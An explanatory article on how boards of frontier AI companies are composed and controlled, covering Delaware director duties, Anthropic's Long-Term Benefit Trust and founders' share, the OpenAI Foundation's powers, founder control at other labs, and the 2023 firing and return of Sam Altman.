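# Boards of directors at frontier AI companies: who sits on them, how independent they are, and whether they can keep up

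## What does a board do, and what is unusual about one at a frontier AI lab?

A board of directors is the group of people legally responsible for overseeing a company. Directors hire and can fire the chief executive and vote on the company's largest decisions, while managers run the business from day to day. Most boards attract little notice outside the business press, but those of frontier AI labs, the companies that develop AI models at or near the highest level of capability, have become an exception. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned to the job within days. OpenAI's rival Anthropic, the maker of Claude, became a listed company on 19 November 2026 with a governance structure that has few precedents. That day the journalist Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*,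 asked who "actually gets to say no" when commercial pressure conflicts with a promise to develop AI responsibly.

### Directors and managers

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware corporations, as are many large American companies. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* requires a company's business to be run "by or under the direction of" its board. At a large company, the directors supervise the people who manage the business. They make decisions by voting, and unless the company's own rules differ, a majority of the directors is a quorum and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, four directors can therefore hold a valid meeting and three of them can pass a motion. A single director who objects can argue, ask for documents or resign, but cannot give orders.

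The main international standard for this work is the *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2025), published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It recommends that boards choose the chief executive, judge that person's performance and plan for a successor. Boards should also guide strategy, approve budgets and oversee big investments and acquisitions. They should decide what kinds of risk the company will accept, and how much, then check that managers stay within those limits.

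Each company partly determines which decisions go to its board. A frontier AI lab's most consequential decision may be whether to release a powerful new model. Yet Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus for managers to defer to the board on such questions. OpenAI's safety framework gives the release decision to the chief executive or someone acting in his place, although a committee of directors can step in.

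Directors also learn most of what they know about the company from the people they supervise. The OECD acknowledges that outside directors do not typically have the same access to information as senior managers. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. But *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that managers at every level have reasons to perform well and report good news, so senior management may receive only a small fraction of the information it needs about risk. A board sits a level above senior management, so it may receive even less.

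Companies in other industries have partial remedies. One is an internal audit team, which tests the company's risk controls and reports to directors, so the managers under examination do not control the findings. The OECD also suggests giving outside directors direct access to the head of risk and letting them hire their own advisers at the company's expense.

### Kinds of director, and the committees they sit on

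An executive director is a board member who also works for the company as a manager. Anthropic has two. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, lists Dario Amodei as chief executive and board member and Daniela Amodei as president and chair of the board. Executive directors know the company in detail, but they cannot judge their own work neutrally.

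An investor director is a board member chosen by shareholders who put money into the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes one such seat before the listing. Holders of preferred stock, the kind venture investors usually buy, elected Yasmin Razavi to it.

An independent director is not an executive and has no tie that would impair judgement. The exact test varies by rule, but according to the OECD, common criteria are that the director has no relationship with the company's management, auditor or large shareholders, and takes no pay from the company beyond director's fees. Such tests are much better at identifying ties that leave a record, such as a salary or a contract, than friendship, gratitude or a shared view of the world. This is one reason the OECD suggests adding positive examples of qualities that make independence likely.

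Frontier labs have added what might be called a mission director, whose role is to protect the company's stated purpose rather than to represent its investors. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. A mission director can also be independent. All directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders as a whole, whoever chose them, and the OECD warns that a board should not act as "an assembly of individual representatives".

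A board observer attends meetings and receives the papers but has no vote. Investors often ask for observer seats. OpenAI instead uses them to keep some people's loyalties with the nonprofit that controls the company. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, is a director of the nonprofit but only an observer on the company's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on the same terms.

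Boards do much of their detailed work in committees. The audit committee oversees the accounts, the outside auditor and usually the internal audit team. A compensation committee sets executives' pay, and a nominating committee looks for new directors and often helps plan for the next chief executive. Risk committees are common at banks and rarer elsewhere. Many companies leave risk to the audit committee, which the OECD thinks can overload it. Delaware law allows a committee to have only one member, and lets the board give a committee almost all of the board's powers. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee resembles a risk committee for AI models, but it belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and oversees safety at both the Foundation and the company.

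The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes two basic duties that every director owes. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before deciding and to read management's information critically, though courts generally intervene only in cases of gross negligence. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and put the company's interests before their own.

### Three legal forms

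The meaning of "for the company" depends on the company's legal form. Directors of an ordinary corporation must obey the law and may treat workers and neighbours well, but their ultimate aim is value for shareholders. Google DeepMind is the clearest example of a lab in this position. Its parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation whose directors answer for search, advertising and cloud computing as well as for the lab. xAI also belongs to a larger firm, SpaceX (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). At companies like these, the board must divide its time between AI safety and unrelated businesses.

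Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company that Delaware has allowed since 2013. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit written into its charter. It does not rank the three. Anthropic's charter commits the company to building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A Delaware court first ruled on PBC directors' duties only in July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) interprets the decision as giving informed and disinterested boards "significant protection and flexibility".

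A PBC's directors may turn down profit for the sake of the public, but the public cannot make them do so, because under the statute they owe no duty to any person merely because the company's conduct affects that person. Anthropic said it created the Trust because of this gap. It wrote that the PBC form makes it legal for directors to balance the public interest against profit, but does not make them directly accountable to anyone other than shareholders.

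A nonprofit controls OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, appoints every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can replace any of them at any time. This power comes from special rights rather than from the Foundation's stake, which was only 26% of the company's equity when the present structure took effect in October 2025. Because OpenAI Group is a PBC, its directors must strike the same three-way balance as Anthropic's. The two companies differ mainly in who the board answers to. OpenAI's answers to a single charity, most of whose directors also sit on the company's board. At Anthropic, the Trust elects a majority of directors, while a share that the founders hold jointly carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

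### Why an AI lab is a hard case

In most companies, concern for shareholders also helps protect everyone else. A carmaker whose brakes fail loses sales and lawsuits, so even a director who cares only about the share price has reason to ask about brakes. This incentive weakens as the possible harm exceeds the company's value, because shareholders can lose no more than their stake. The dangers that Campos and colleagues discuss range from cyberattacks and biological weapons to human extinction.

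For example, suppose a lab worth $1 trillion is considering a release that has a 99% chance of adding $50 billion to its value and a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, which would bankrupt it. For shareholders, the expected result is 0.99 × $50 billion − 0.01 × $1 trillion, a gain of $39.5 billion. With everyone's losses included, it is 0.99 × $50 billion − 0.01 × $10 trillion, a loss of $50.5 billion. A board that considered only its shareholders' interests would approve the release, and that would be the right decision for them.

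In other dangerous industries, regulators take part of this decision away from the company. American aviation rules require that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and no airline board can choose a different figure. The OECD's principles also rely on governments to set the boundaries within which boards work, and do not expect directors to resolve major social problems alone. Campos and colleagues found in 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly stated a tolerable level of risk like aviation's, so each was setting one implicitly through the safeguards it chose. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed Anthropic's Trust, report in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the founders had in mind that laws and norms did not yet limit AI companies as they limit the makers of other powerful technologies. Where that is still true, a handful of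 directors may be deciding how much risk is acceptable, which a public authority decides in other industries.

The directors also have to settle it without agreed facts. Audit committees work with accounting rules that took generations to develop. No comparable rules exist for converting an AI model's test results into a probability of disaster. Campos and colleagues propose that labs ask panels of experts to estimate the link. In their example, which they label fictional, a score of 60% on a hacking test would trigger a particular level of security, to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. They say that establishing such links remains challenging. When two well-qualified people disagree about whether a model is safe, the directors have no standard method for deciding between them. When Christiano joined the Foundation's board, he called alignment (getting AI systems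 to act as people intend) "a difficult technical problem" that had become more pressing as capabilities advanced.

A frontier lab can also grow into a very different company within one director's term, which in Delaware is normally one year, or up to three if the board staggers its elections. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. Anthropic's board has grown much more slowly, from five seats in 2023, when the Trust was new, to seven in October 2026, one of them empty. The OECD tells boards to check, after a material change in the company's size or complexity, whether their governance still fits. At a lab, that could mean checking almost continuously.

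### Expertise, independence and capacity

People who call a board weak may mean that it lacks expertise, independence or capacity. Directors lack expertise if they don't understand the technology well enough to judge what managers tell them. They lack independence if their money, friendships or careers make it hard to say no. They lack capacity if they don't have the hours, staff and timely information to do the work before a decision is made. A board can have any two of these qualities without the third.

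Managers at Harrow, an imaginary lab, want to release a model on Monday. Their 200-page report concludes that the model cannot help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The conclusion is wrong because the testers gave the model one attempt at each task, and it usually succeeds when given ten.

Three different boards could all approve Harrow's release and look identical from outside. The first is made up of AI researchers with no stake in the company and demanding jobs elsewhere. Any of them would spot the flaw on page 140, but the report arrives on Friday evening and nobody reads that far. The second has the same researchers, but with a month to read the report, a staff of five, and most of their savings in Harrow shares. They find the flaw and talk themselves into leaving the fix for the next version. The third is made up of retired judges who own no shares and have the same month, with a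 staff of lawyers. They read every page but don't know that the number of attempts matters.

The remedies differ, however, because more time would not help the shareholding researchers and stricter rules on share ownership would not help the judges. Fixing one weakness can also make another worse, because people who know frontier AI well have often worked at the labs, and people who have run large organisations are often still running them. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, which gave him some of his expertise but also a past tie to the company he now helps to oversee. The OpenAI Foundation has also added David Vélez, chief executive of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the financial company BNY, to both of OpenAI's boards. Vas Narasimhan, whom the Trust appointed to Anthropic's board, is chief executive of Novartis and has overseen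 the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, according to Anthropic.

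## Who chooses the directors, and who can remove them?

A director who spots a flaw in a safety report, and has time to act on it, may still hesitate if saying no could get them removed. At an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, usually every year, and under Delaware's default rules the holders of a majority of the votes can remove one at any time without giving a reason. OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken most of this power away from their investors. At each company, a small group that picks its own successors now holds much of it, although Anthropic's founders also hold a large part.

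### OpenAI's two boards

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, so an investor who owns a tenth of the company can't elect any of them. OpenAI lists the Foundation's directors on its website but doesn't explain how they were chosen. In charities with no voting members, the sitting directors normally choose new directors, and the Foundation appears to work this way.

OpenAI lists eight directors, including Sam Altman. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reported the arrival of Vélez and Vince in July. With Christiano, that makes eleven if nobody has left. All but Kolter and Christiano also sit on the company's board.

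The overlap makes the power of removal harder to use. Suppose the company's board approves a release that Kolter and Christiano consider reckless, and they ask the Foundation to replace the directors who voted for it. With all eleven Foundation directors present, they need six votes, so at least four must come from directors who also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by campaigners who had opposed OpenAI's original plan, warns that the Foundation's power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless" if the shared directors turn out to be loyal mainly to the company.

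OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The argument has some merit, because a Foundation director who also sits on the company's board gets the company's papers and can question its managers. A fully separate board might be more willing to fire people but have less information for deciding who should go.

Accounts conflict over whether anyone besides the OpenAI Foundation can remove the company's directors. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced in October 2025 that the Foundation had the sole power to appoint and remove them, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. But the campaign Not For Private Gain found in the company's filings that a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can also remove directors, though shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve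 months. The campaign's account is probably more reliable, because it is more specific and cites the filings.

This route would be hard to use against the Foundation's wishes. When the restructuring closed, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the shares, the Foundation held 26%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. If the Foundation voted against a removal, its opponents would need two-thirds of all shares, or about 90% of those the Foundation did not own, which they could not reach without Microsoft. Any shares OpenAI has sold since then would have reduced the Foundation's percentage and made removal somewhat easier. If the opponents succeeded, they could remove three of the nine directors in a year, but the Foundation would choose the replacements. The threat of removal might still influence a director who wants to keep the job.

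The arrangement could come under pressure if OpenAI lists its shares, which Dina reports it may do in 2027. If the structure hurts OpenAI's valuation, one person Fortune (2026) interviewed would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement.

### Anthropic's Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four directors through Class T stock, which now consists of a single share. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, in which the founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes. Neither of these shares has any claim on profits.

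The Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so its trustees serve a stated aim rather than named beneficiaries. They must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic strikes the three-way balance required of a PBC. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, after a year-long search, and the trustees have chosen new colleagues since. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that the trustees appoint by majority vote after giving notice to the board's nominating committee, and that they serve one-year terms they can renew without limit. The notice lets the company object before the vote but doesn't give it a veto. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee.

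Four of the five trustee positions were filled in late November 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but they can evidently go on to work there. The fifth position fell vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

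Unlike most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, Anthropic's trustees don't sit on the company's board, so they never have to vote on their own removal as directors, but they also see less of the company. The prospectus explicitly denies them authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can advise executives, and Anthropic must warn them before certain major steps, which according to loops include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. The 2024 version of the company's charter gave them five calendar days' notice of a large share transfer, which is enough time to replace a director if they already know whom they want.

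Suppose the trustees learned that Anthropic was about to release a model they thought dangerous. They could not forbid the release, but they could urge their four directors to vote against it and replace any who refused. Four of the board's seven votes would be enough to block the release. If the chief executive, Dario Amodei, defied the decision, the same four directors could dismiss him from that job, but he would remain a director because only the general shareholder vote can remove him from the board.

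The Trust may not fully control all four seats. Zinner reports that one of them requires additional approval. If that approval comes from anyone outside the Trust, the trustees fully control only three seats, one short of a majority.

### The founders' share

Anthropic created the Class F share for its listing. The share belongs to the Founder LLC, whose members are the seven co-founders. The Class A shares, which the public can buy, together carry the remaining 49.9% of the vote. In September 2026, Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve the founders' voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

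If every other holder of voting shares opposed the founders on a motion, the founders would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. If 60% of the Class A votes favoured a motion and the founders used their special share against it, the motion would get 0.6 × 49.9%, or about 30% of the total. But if most of the founders can't agree how to vote, their share follows the split among Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The same motion would then pass with 60%.

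This control does not depend on how much of the company the founders own. Lichtenberg puts each founder's holding at about 240 million ordinary shares and equates 846.8 million shares with about 5% of the company, so the seven together owned roughly a tenth of Anthropic before it sold new stock. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company. The Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the vote, and new share issues don't dilute that vote.

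The listing reduced outside investors' power to choose directors. Before it, holders of preferred stock filled Razavi's seat, and holders of common stock elected the two Amodeis. The general vote now fills all three seats, so the founders can decide who gets the one that investors used to control. Amazon and Google, two of the largest investors, can't take part in that vote because they hold Class N shares, which have no vote on general matters. By Zinner's count, they held 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock after the offering.

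### What one empty seat did

Jay Kreps, one of the four directors the Trust had elected, resigned in May 2026. That left three Trust-elected directors (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and three others (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi). As loops found, the charter that Anthropic adopted in September let the chief executive break ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. The March 2025 charter already contained a similar rule, before Kreps's resignation created the vacancy.

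The table shows what happens when the three Trust-elected directors, or four on a full board, all disagree with the other three.

| State of the board | Trust-elected directors propose a motion | The other directors propose a motion |
|---|---|---|
| All seven seats filled | Passes 4–3 | Fails 3–4 |
| One Trust seat empty, nobody breaks ties | Fails 3–3 | Fails 3–3 |
| One Trust seat empty, chief executive breaks ties | Fails 3–4 | Passes 4–3 |

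With a full board, the Trust's directors could pass a motion to delay a release or defeat a motion to approve one. While the seat was empty and the tie-break was in force, they could do neither if the other directors all voted against them, even though the Trust still had the right to a majority.

In a vote to dismiss Dario Amodei, his conflict of interest would take away the extra vote. The motion would still fail at 3–3 if he cast his ordinary vote against it and the other two joined him. The vacancy also left the Trust-elected directors one short of the four they needed to hold a valid meeting by themselves under the default quorum rule.

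No public evidence shows that Anthropic's board split in this way during the vacancy, and directors often don't vote with the people who elected them. The trustees could also have restored their majority at any time by appointing someone. But the seat was still empty on 7 October, about five months after Kreps left, and loops urged the Trust to fill it. The Trust had also been slow to fill vacancies in 2024, when, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, it had not yet replaced two departed trustees or filled another empty board seat.

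It is unclear whether the Trust has filled Kreps's seat since October. Zinner, writing two days after the listing, says the Trust has the right to elect four directors, but that doesn't show that all four are in office. It is also unclear whether the tie-break rule survived the new charter Anthropic adopted for the listing. If the seat is filled, the rule matters only when a director is absent or has to sit out a vote. If the seat is empty and the rule is gone, each side can block the other, so the Trust's directors could at least stop a release that needed the board's approval.

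### Overriding the Trust

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it called the arrangement an experiment and said that sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The thresholds would rise as the Trust gained seats. The company wanted to be able to fix a bad design, but also to stop people from undoing a good one at a critical moment.

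In 2024, changing the provisions on the Trust in Anthropic's charter required approval from 75% of the board and a supermajority of shareholders, so a Trust that had elected most of the directors could expect them to protect it. The March 2025 version set the shareholder requirement at either 85% of the voting stock or a combination of 75% of the founders' shares, half of the earliest preferred stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. Investors' role in such votes troubled some observers. Fortune describes a paper that rates Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's overall, but notes that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the Trust.

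By September 2026 the override was harder to find. In that month's charter, loops saw nothing that would let other shareholders overrule the Trust, and converting the Trust's special share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent, so loops concluded that any mechanism for dissolving the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Another private document, the voting agreement, could conceivably commit the Trust to appointing directors in certain ways.

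The listing gave votes to a new group, Anthropic's employees other than the co-founders. They receive Class E stock, which has no economic value and which Anthropic says carries votes "only on certain limited matters". Popular AI summarizes these matters as specified protections. They seem to include the Trust, because Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

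If that reading is right, the Trust's survival now depends less on investors, whose commercial pressure it was supposed to resist, and largely on the founders, two of whom run the company that the Trust's directors supervise. Employees might well side with the trustees in a dispute over safety, and a founder who wanted to abolish the Trust would have to persuade a workforce that includes many safety researchers. But these employees work for the founders, and many own shares that could lose value if the company delayed a product.

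An override is different from a lawsuit to make the trustees follow their own rules. The trust agreement allows such lawsuits by the company and by shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* first treated this as alarming, then reported that someone independent of the company had said such provisions are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules. It had not verified that explanation.

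Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T share disappears or passes to someone who doesn't support the company's mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. But the body that Anthropic created to hold them to that duty would no longer be there to do so.

### After the founders

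The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the Founder LLC for 90 days. Up to four can therefore leave without affecting its 50.1%. The Class T share has no expiry date.

When the founders' share goes, holders of Class A stock will decide the general vote for the first time. But Anthropic will also adopt a staggered board, divided into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms, with only one group up for election each year. With seven directors, the groups would probably have two, two and three members. Under Delaware's default rules, shareholders can remove a director of a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct, and not for a disagreement about strategy.

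An investor who bought most of the Class A stock after the founders had gone could win at most three seats, because the Trust would still elect four directors. If those three seats were spread evenly across the groups, winning them all would take three annual elections. KSL notes that companies once favoured staggered elections as a defence against hostile takeovers, and that major American companies have largely abandoned them in this century because electing every director each year makes directors more responsive to shareholders. Anthropic's concern about AI falling into the wrong hands gives it a reason to prefer staggered elections.

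The trustees would gain the most power if the founders left. Mowshowitz expects the Trust would then run Anthropic, and considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. No founder majority would balance its choices, and its members would still select one another.

### Founder control at other labs

Founders control many technology companies, usually through shares with extra votes. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. Ritter also found that since 1980 such companies had beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while technology companies with one class had trailed by 2.4 points. On average, founder control may therefore do investors little harm, but stock returns don't measure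 how a company treats everyone else.

Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Webull, a brokerage platform, which is enough to elect or remove the entire board by himself. At Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held slightly more than half of the votes in 2025, through shares with ten votes each, so they could do the same if they agreed. Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, which owns xAI, has significant voting power through a dual-class structure, Webull reports. None of these companies has a separate body like Anthropic's Trust with the right to choose most of the directors. Page, Brin and Zuckerberg give up votes as they sell their shares with extra votes, while Anthropic's founders can sell or donate nearly all their stock without losing any of the Class F share's power.

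Much less is known about labs that remain private, because they don't have to publish a prospectus or the annual statement in which listed American companies describe their directors and largest shareholders. Anyone can buy a Delaware company's charter from the state, as several people did with Anthropic's, but the important terms may be in private agreements that the charter only refers to. DeepSeek, the best-known private Chinese lab, grew out of a hedge fund that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also started, so it has had less need than most for outside investors who might ask for board seats.

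Chinese labs that list in Hong Kong, as Zhipu and MiniMax did in January 2026, have to disclose more. The exchange requires at least three independent non-executive directors, and they must make up at least a third of the board. Founders' shares with extra votes count for only one vote each when shareholders appoint or remove an independent director, though a founder with enough ordinary shares could still choose these directors. Anthropic's rules contain no equivalent limit for the three seats that its general vote fills.

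Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, has an older arrangement that resembles Anthropic's Trust. The Alibaba Partnership, which elects its own new members, has the right to nominate a simple majority of the board. But the partners are mainly senior managers who own shares in the company, so their power protects management from investors. Anthropic's trustees are supposed to be independent of both management and investors.

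The table below gives the latest known arrangements for each board. It includes documents that were private when last reported, though Anthropic may have released some of its agreements during the listing.

| Board or body | Seats | Who appoints | Who can remove | Private documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Eleven, if nobody has left since September 2026 | Apparently the sitting directors | Apparently fellow directors | A 2024 document on the safety committee's powers |
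| OpenAI Group | Nine, on the same assumption | The Foundation | The Foundation, or two-thirds of shareholders within a yearly limit | Full terms of the Foundation's right to extra shares |
| Anthropic's Trust | Five, one vacant in November 2026 | The trustees | The trustees, by not renewing a one-year term; other routes unclear | Trust agreement (October 2026) |
| Anthropic: Class T directors | Four; one was vacant on 7 October 2026 | The Trust, with an extra approval for one seat | The Trust | Voting agreement (October 2026) |
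| Anthropic: other directors | Three | General vote, 50.1% of it held by the Founder LLC | The same voters | Investors' rights agreement (October 2026) |
| Meta | Whole board | Shareholders; Zuckerberg has about 60% of votes | The same voters | Not known |
| Alphabet | Whole board | Shareholders; Page and Brin had just over half of votes in 2025 | The same voters | Not known |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Whole board | Shareholders; Musk has significant voting power | Not known | Not known |

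## Why could OpenAI's board not make its firing of Sam Altman stick in 2023?

A nonprofit already controlled OpenAI in 2023, and no shareholder could vote out the nonprofit's directors. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI without getting a board seat (OPB, *How OpenAI's origins explain the Sam Altman drama*, 2023). The board therefore had unusual freedom to fire its chief executive. Yet four days after firing Sam Altman, it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats.

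### From nine directors to six

The board began 2023 with nine members and had lost three by mid-July. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reconstructs the changes from archived web pages and the nonprofit's filings. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, announced in March that he was leaving, citing the appearance of a conflict of interest because he had also co-founded Inflection AI, a competitor. But according to Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023), Altman had insisted that he leave. Shivon Zilis, who had close ties to OpenAI's estranged co-founder Elon Musk, resigned the same month for reasons Loeber could not establish. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left in July to run for president.

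The board did not replace the directors who had left. Willison's *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* summarises a New York Times report that the directors had been fighting for over a year, partly about who should fill the empty seats. When a board elects its own members, the side that fills the seats may also win later disputes, so a divided board has good reason to deadlock over appointments.

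Of the six remaining directors, three worked for OpenAI. They were Altman, the president Greg Brockman (who chaired the board) and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The outsiders were unpaid and oversaw a company of roughly 770 people. According to press reports that autumn, investors were preparing to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

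The departures made it possible to remove Altman. Sutskever testified in October 2025, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*).

Loeber thinks the firing would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed. The vote count only partly supports this. If all three had stayed and backed Altman, the four directors who removed him would have lost 5–4. With two, the vote would have tied 4–4 and Altman would have kept his job. With only one, the four would still have won 4–3, unless the extra director persuaded one of them to change sides. It is also far from certain that all three would have backed Altman, especially Hoffman, whom he had just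 pushed out.

### From the firing to the return

The directors began discussing Altman's removal early that autumn, according to The Star's *OpenAI's Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed people familiar with the board's thinking. In October Altman tried to have Toner removed from the board over a research paper she had co-written that included some criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He reportedly told some directors that McCauley had said Toner obviously had to go, which McCauley disputed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the account differed significantly from Altman's recollection.

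On Friday 17 November, the four other directors met without inviting Brockman. They fired Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. Minutes later they took away Brockman's board seat, and he quit the company in protest. Fortune (2023) reported that the directors had not consulted OpenAI's largest investors. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

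The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with its members, which hindered their work, but it gave no example. The Star reports that in later talks Altman offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views while he lobbied against Toner. The directors were wary because an apology for one incident could make it look like the only reason for the firing. Their caution is understandable, but it left 770 employees with no evidence by which to judge the accusation. The day after the announcement, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the cause was a "breakdown in communication", which sounds much less serious than dishonesty.

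By Saturday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers preparing a new company for people who left OpenAI, according to internal documents described in California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*. Nadella testified in 2026 that he did not want Altman's group to start its own company, or recruiters to hire away the staff. Meanwhile, OpenAI's executives and investors were pressing for Altman's return. Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023) reported that by Sunday the talks had stalled over who would sit on the board.

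Sutskever testified that over the weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call and were excited by the idea, he said, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the discussions ended almost at once. Sutskever opposed the merger, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all.

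The board then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts. Nearly all the employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman came back.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive under a new three-member board: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; the economist Larry Summers; and D'Angelo. Neither Altman nor Brockman got his board seat back at first. On 29 November, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would get an observer seat, and the new board promised an independent review.

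### What the directors say they were not told

Toner gave her fullest public account in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright. In excerpts quoted in the forum post *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, she said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She said Altman did not tell them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while he presented himself as a director without a financial interest. She also said he gave them inaccurate information on several occasions about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

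The ChatGPT example is weaker than it sounds. Commenters on the post point out that OpenAI saw ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview" and that the underlying model had been available to software developers since March 2022. One commenter suggests that the omission would be more telling if the board had spent its meetings on trivial matters, or if a director had asked about new products and not been told about ChatGPT. Toner's claim about the safety processes is more serious because checking them was part of the board's job, but she gave no details outsiders could verify.

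Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, and several of the people involved testified under oath. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable purpose to enrich themselves. In video testimony, Toner said no single event had led to the firing, and described a pattern in Altman's behaviour related to his honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley told the court that OpenAI's structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

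Murati, who had worked with Altman every day, supported part of this account. She testified that he would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", and that he was sometimes deceptive with her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

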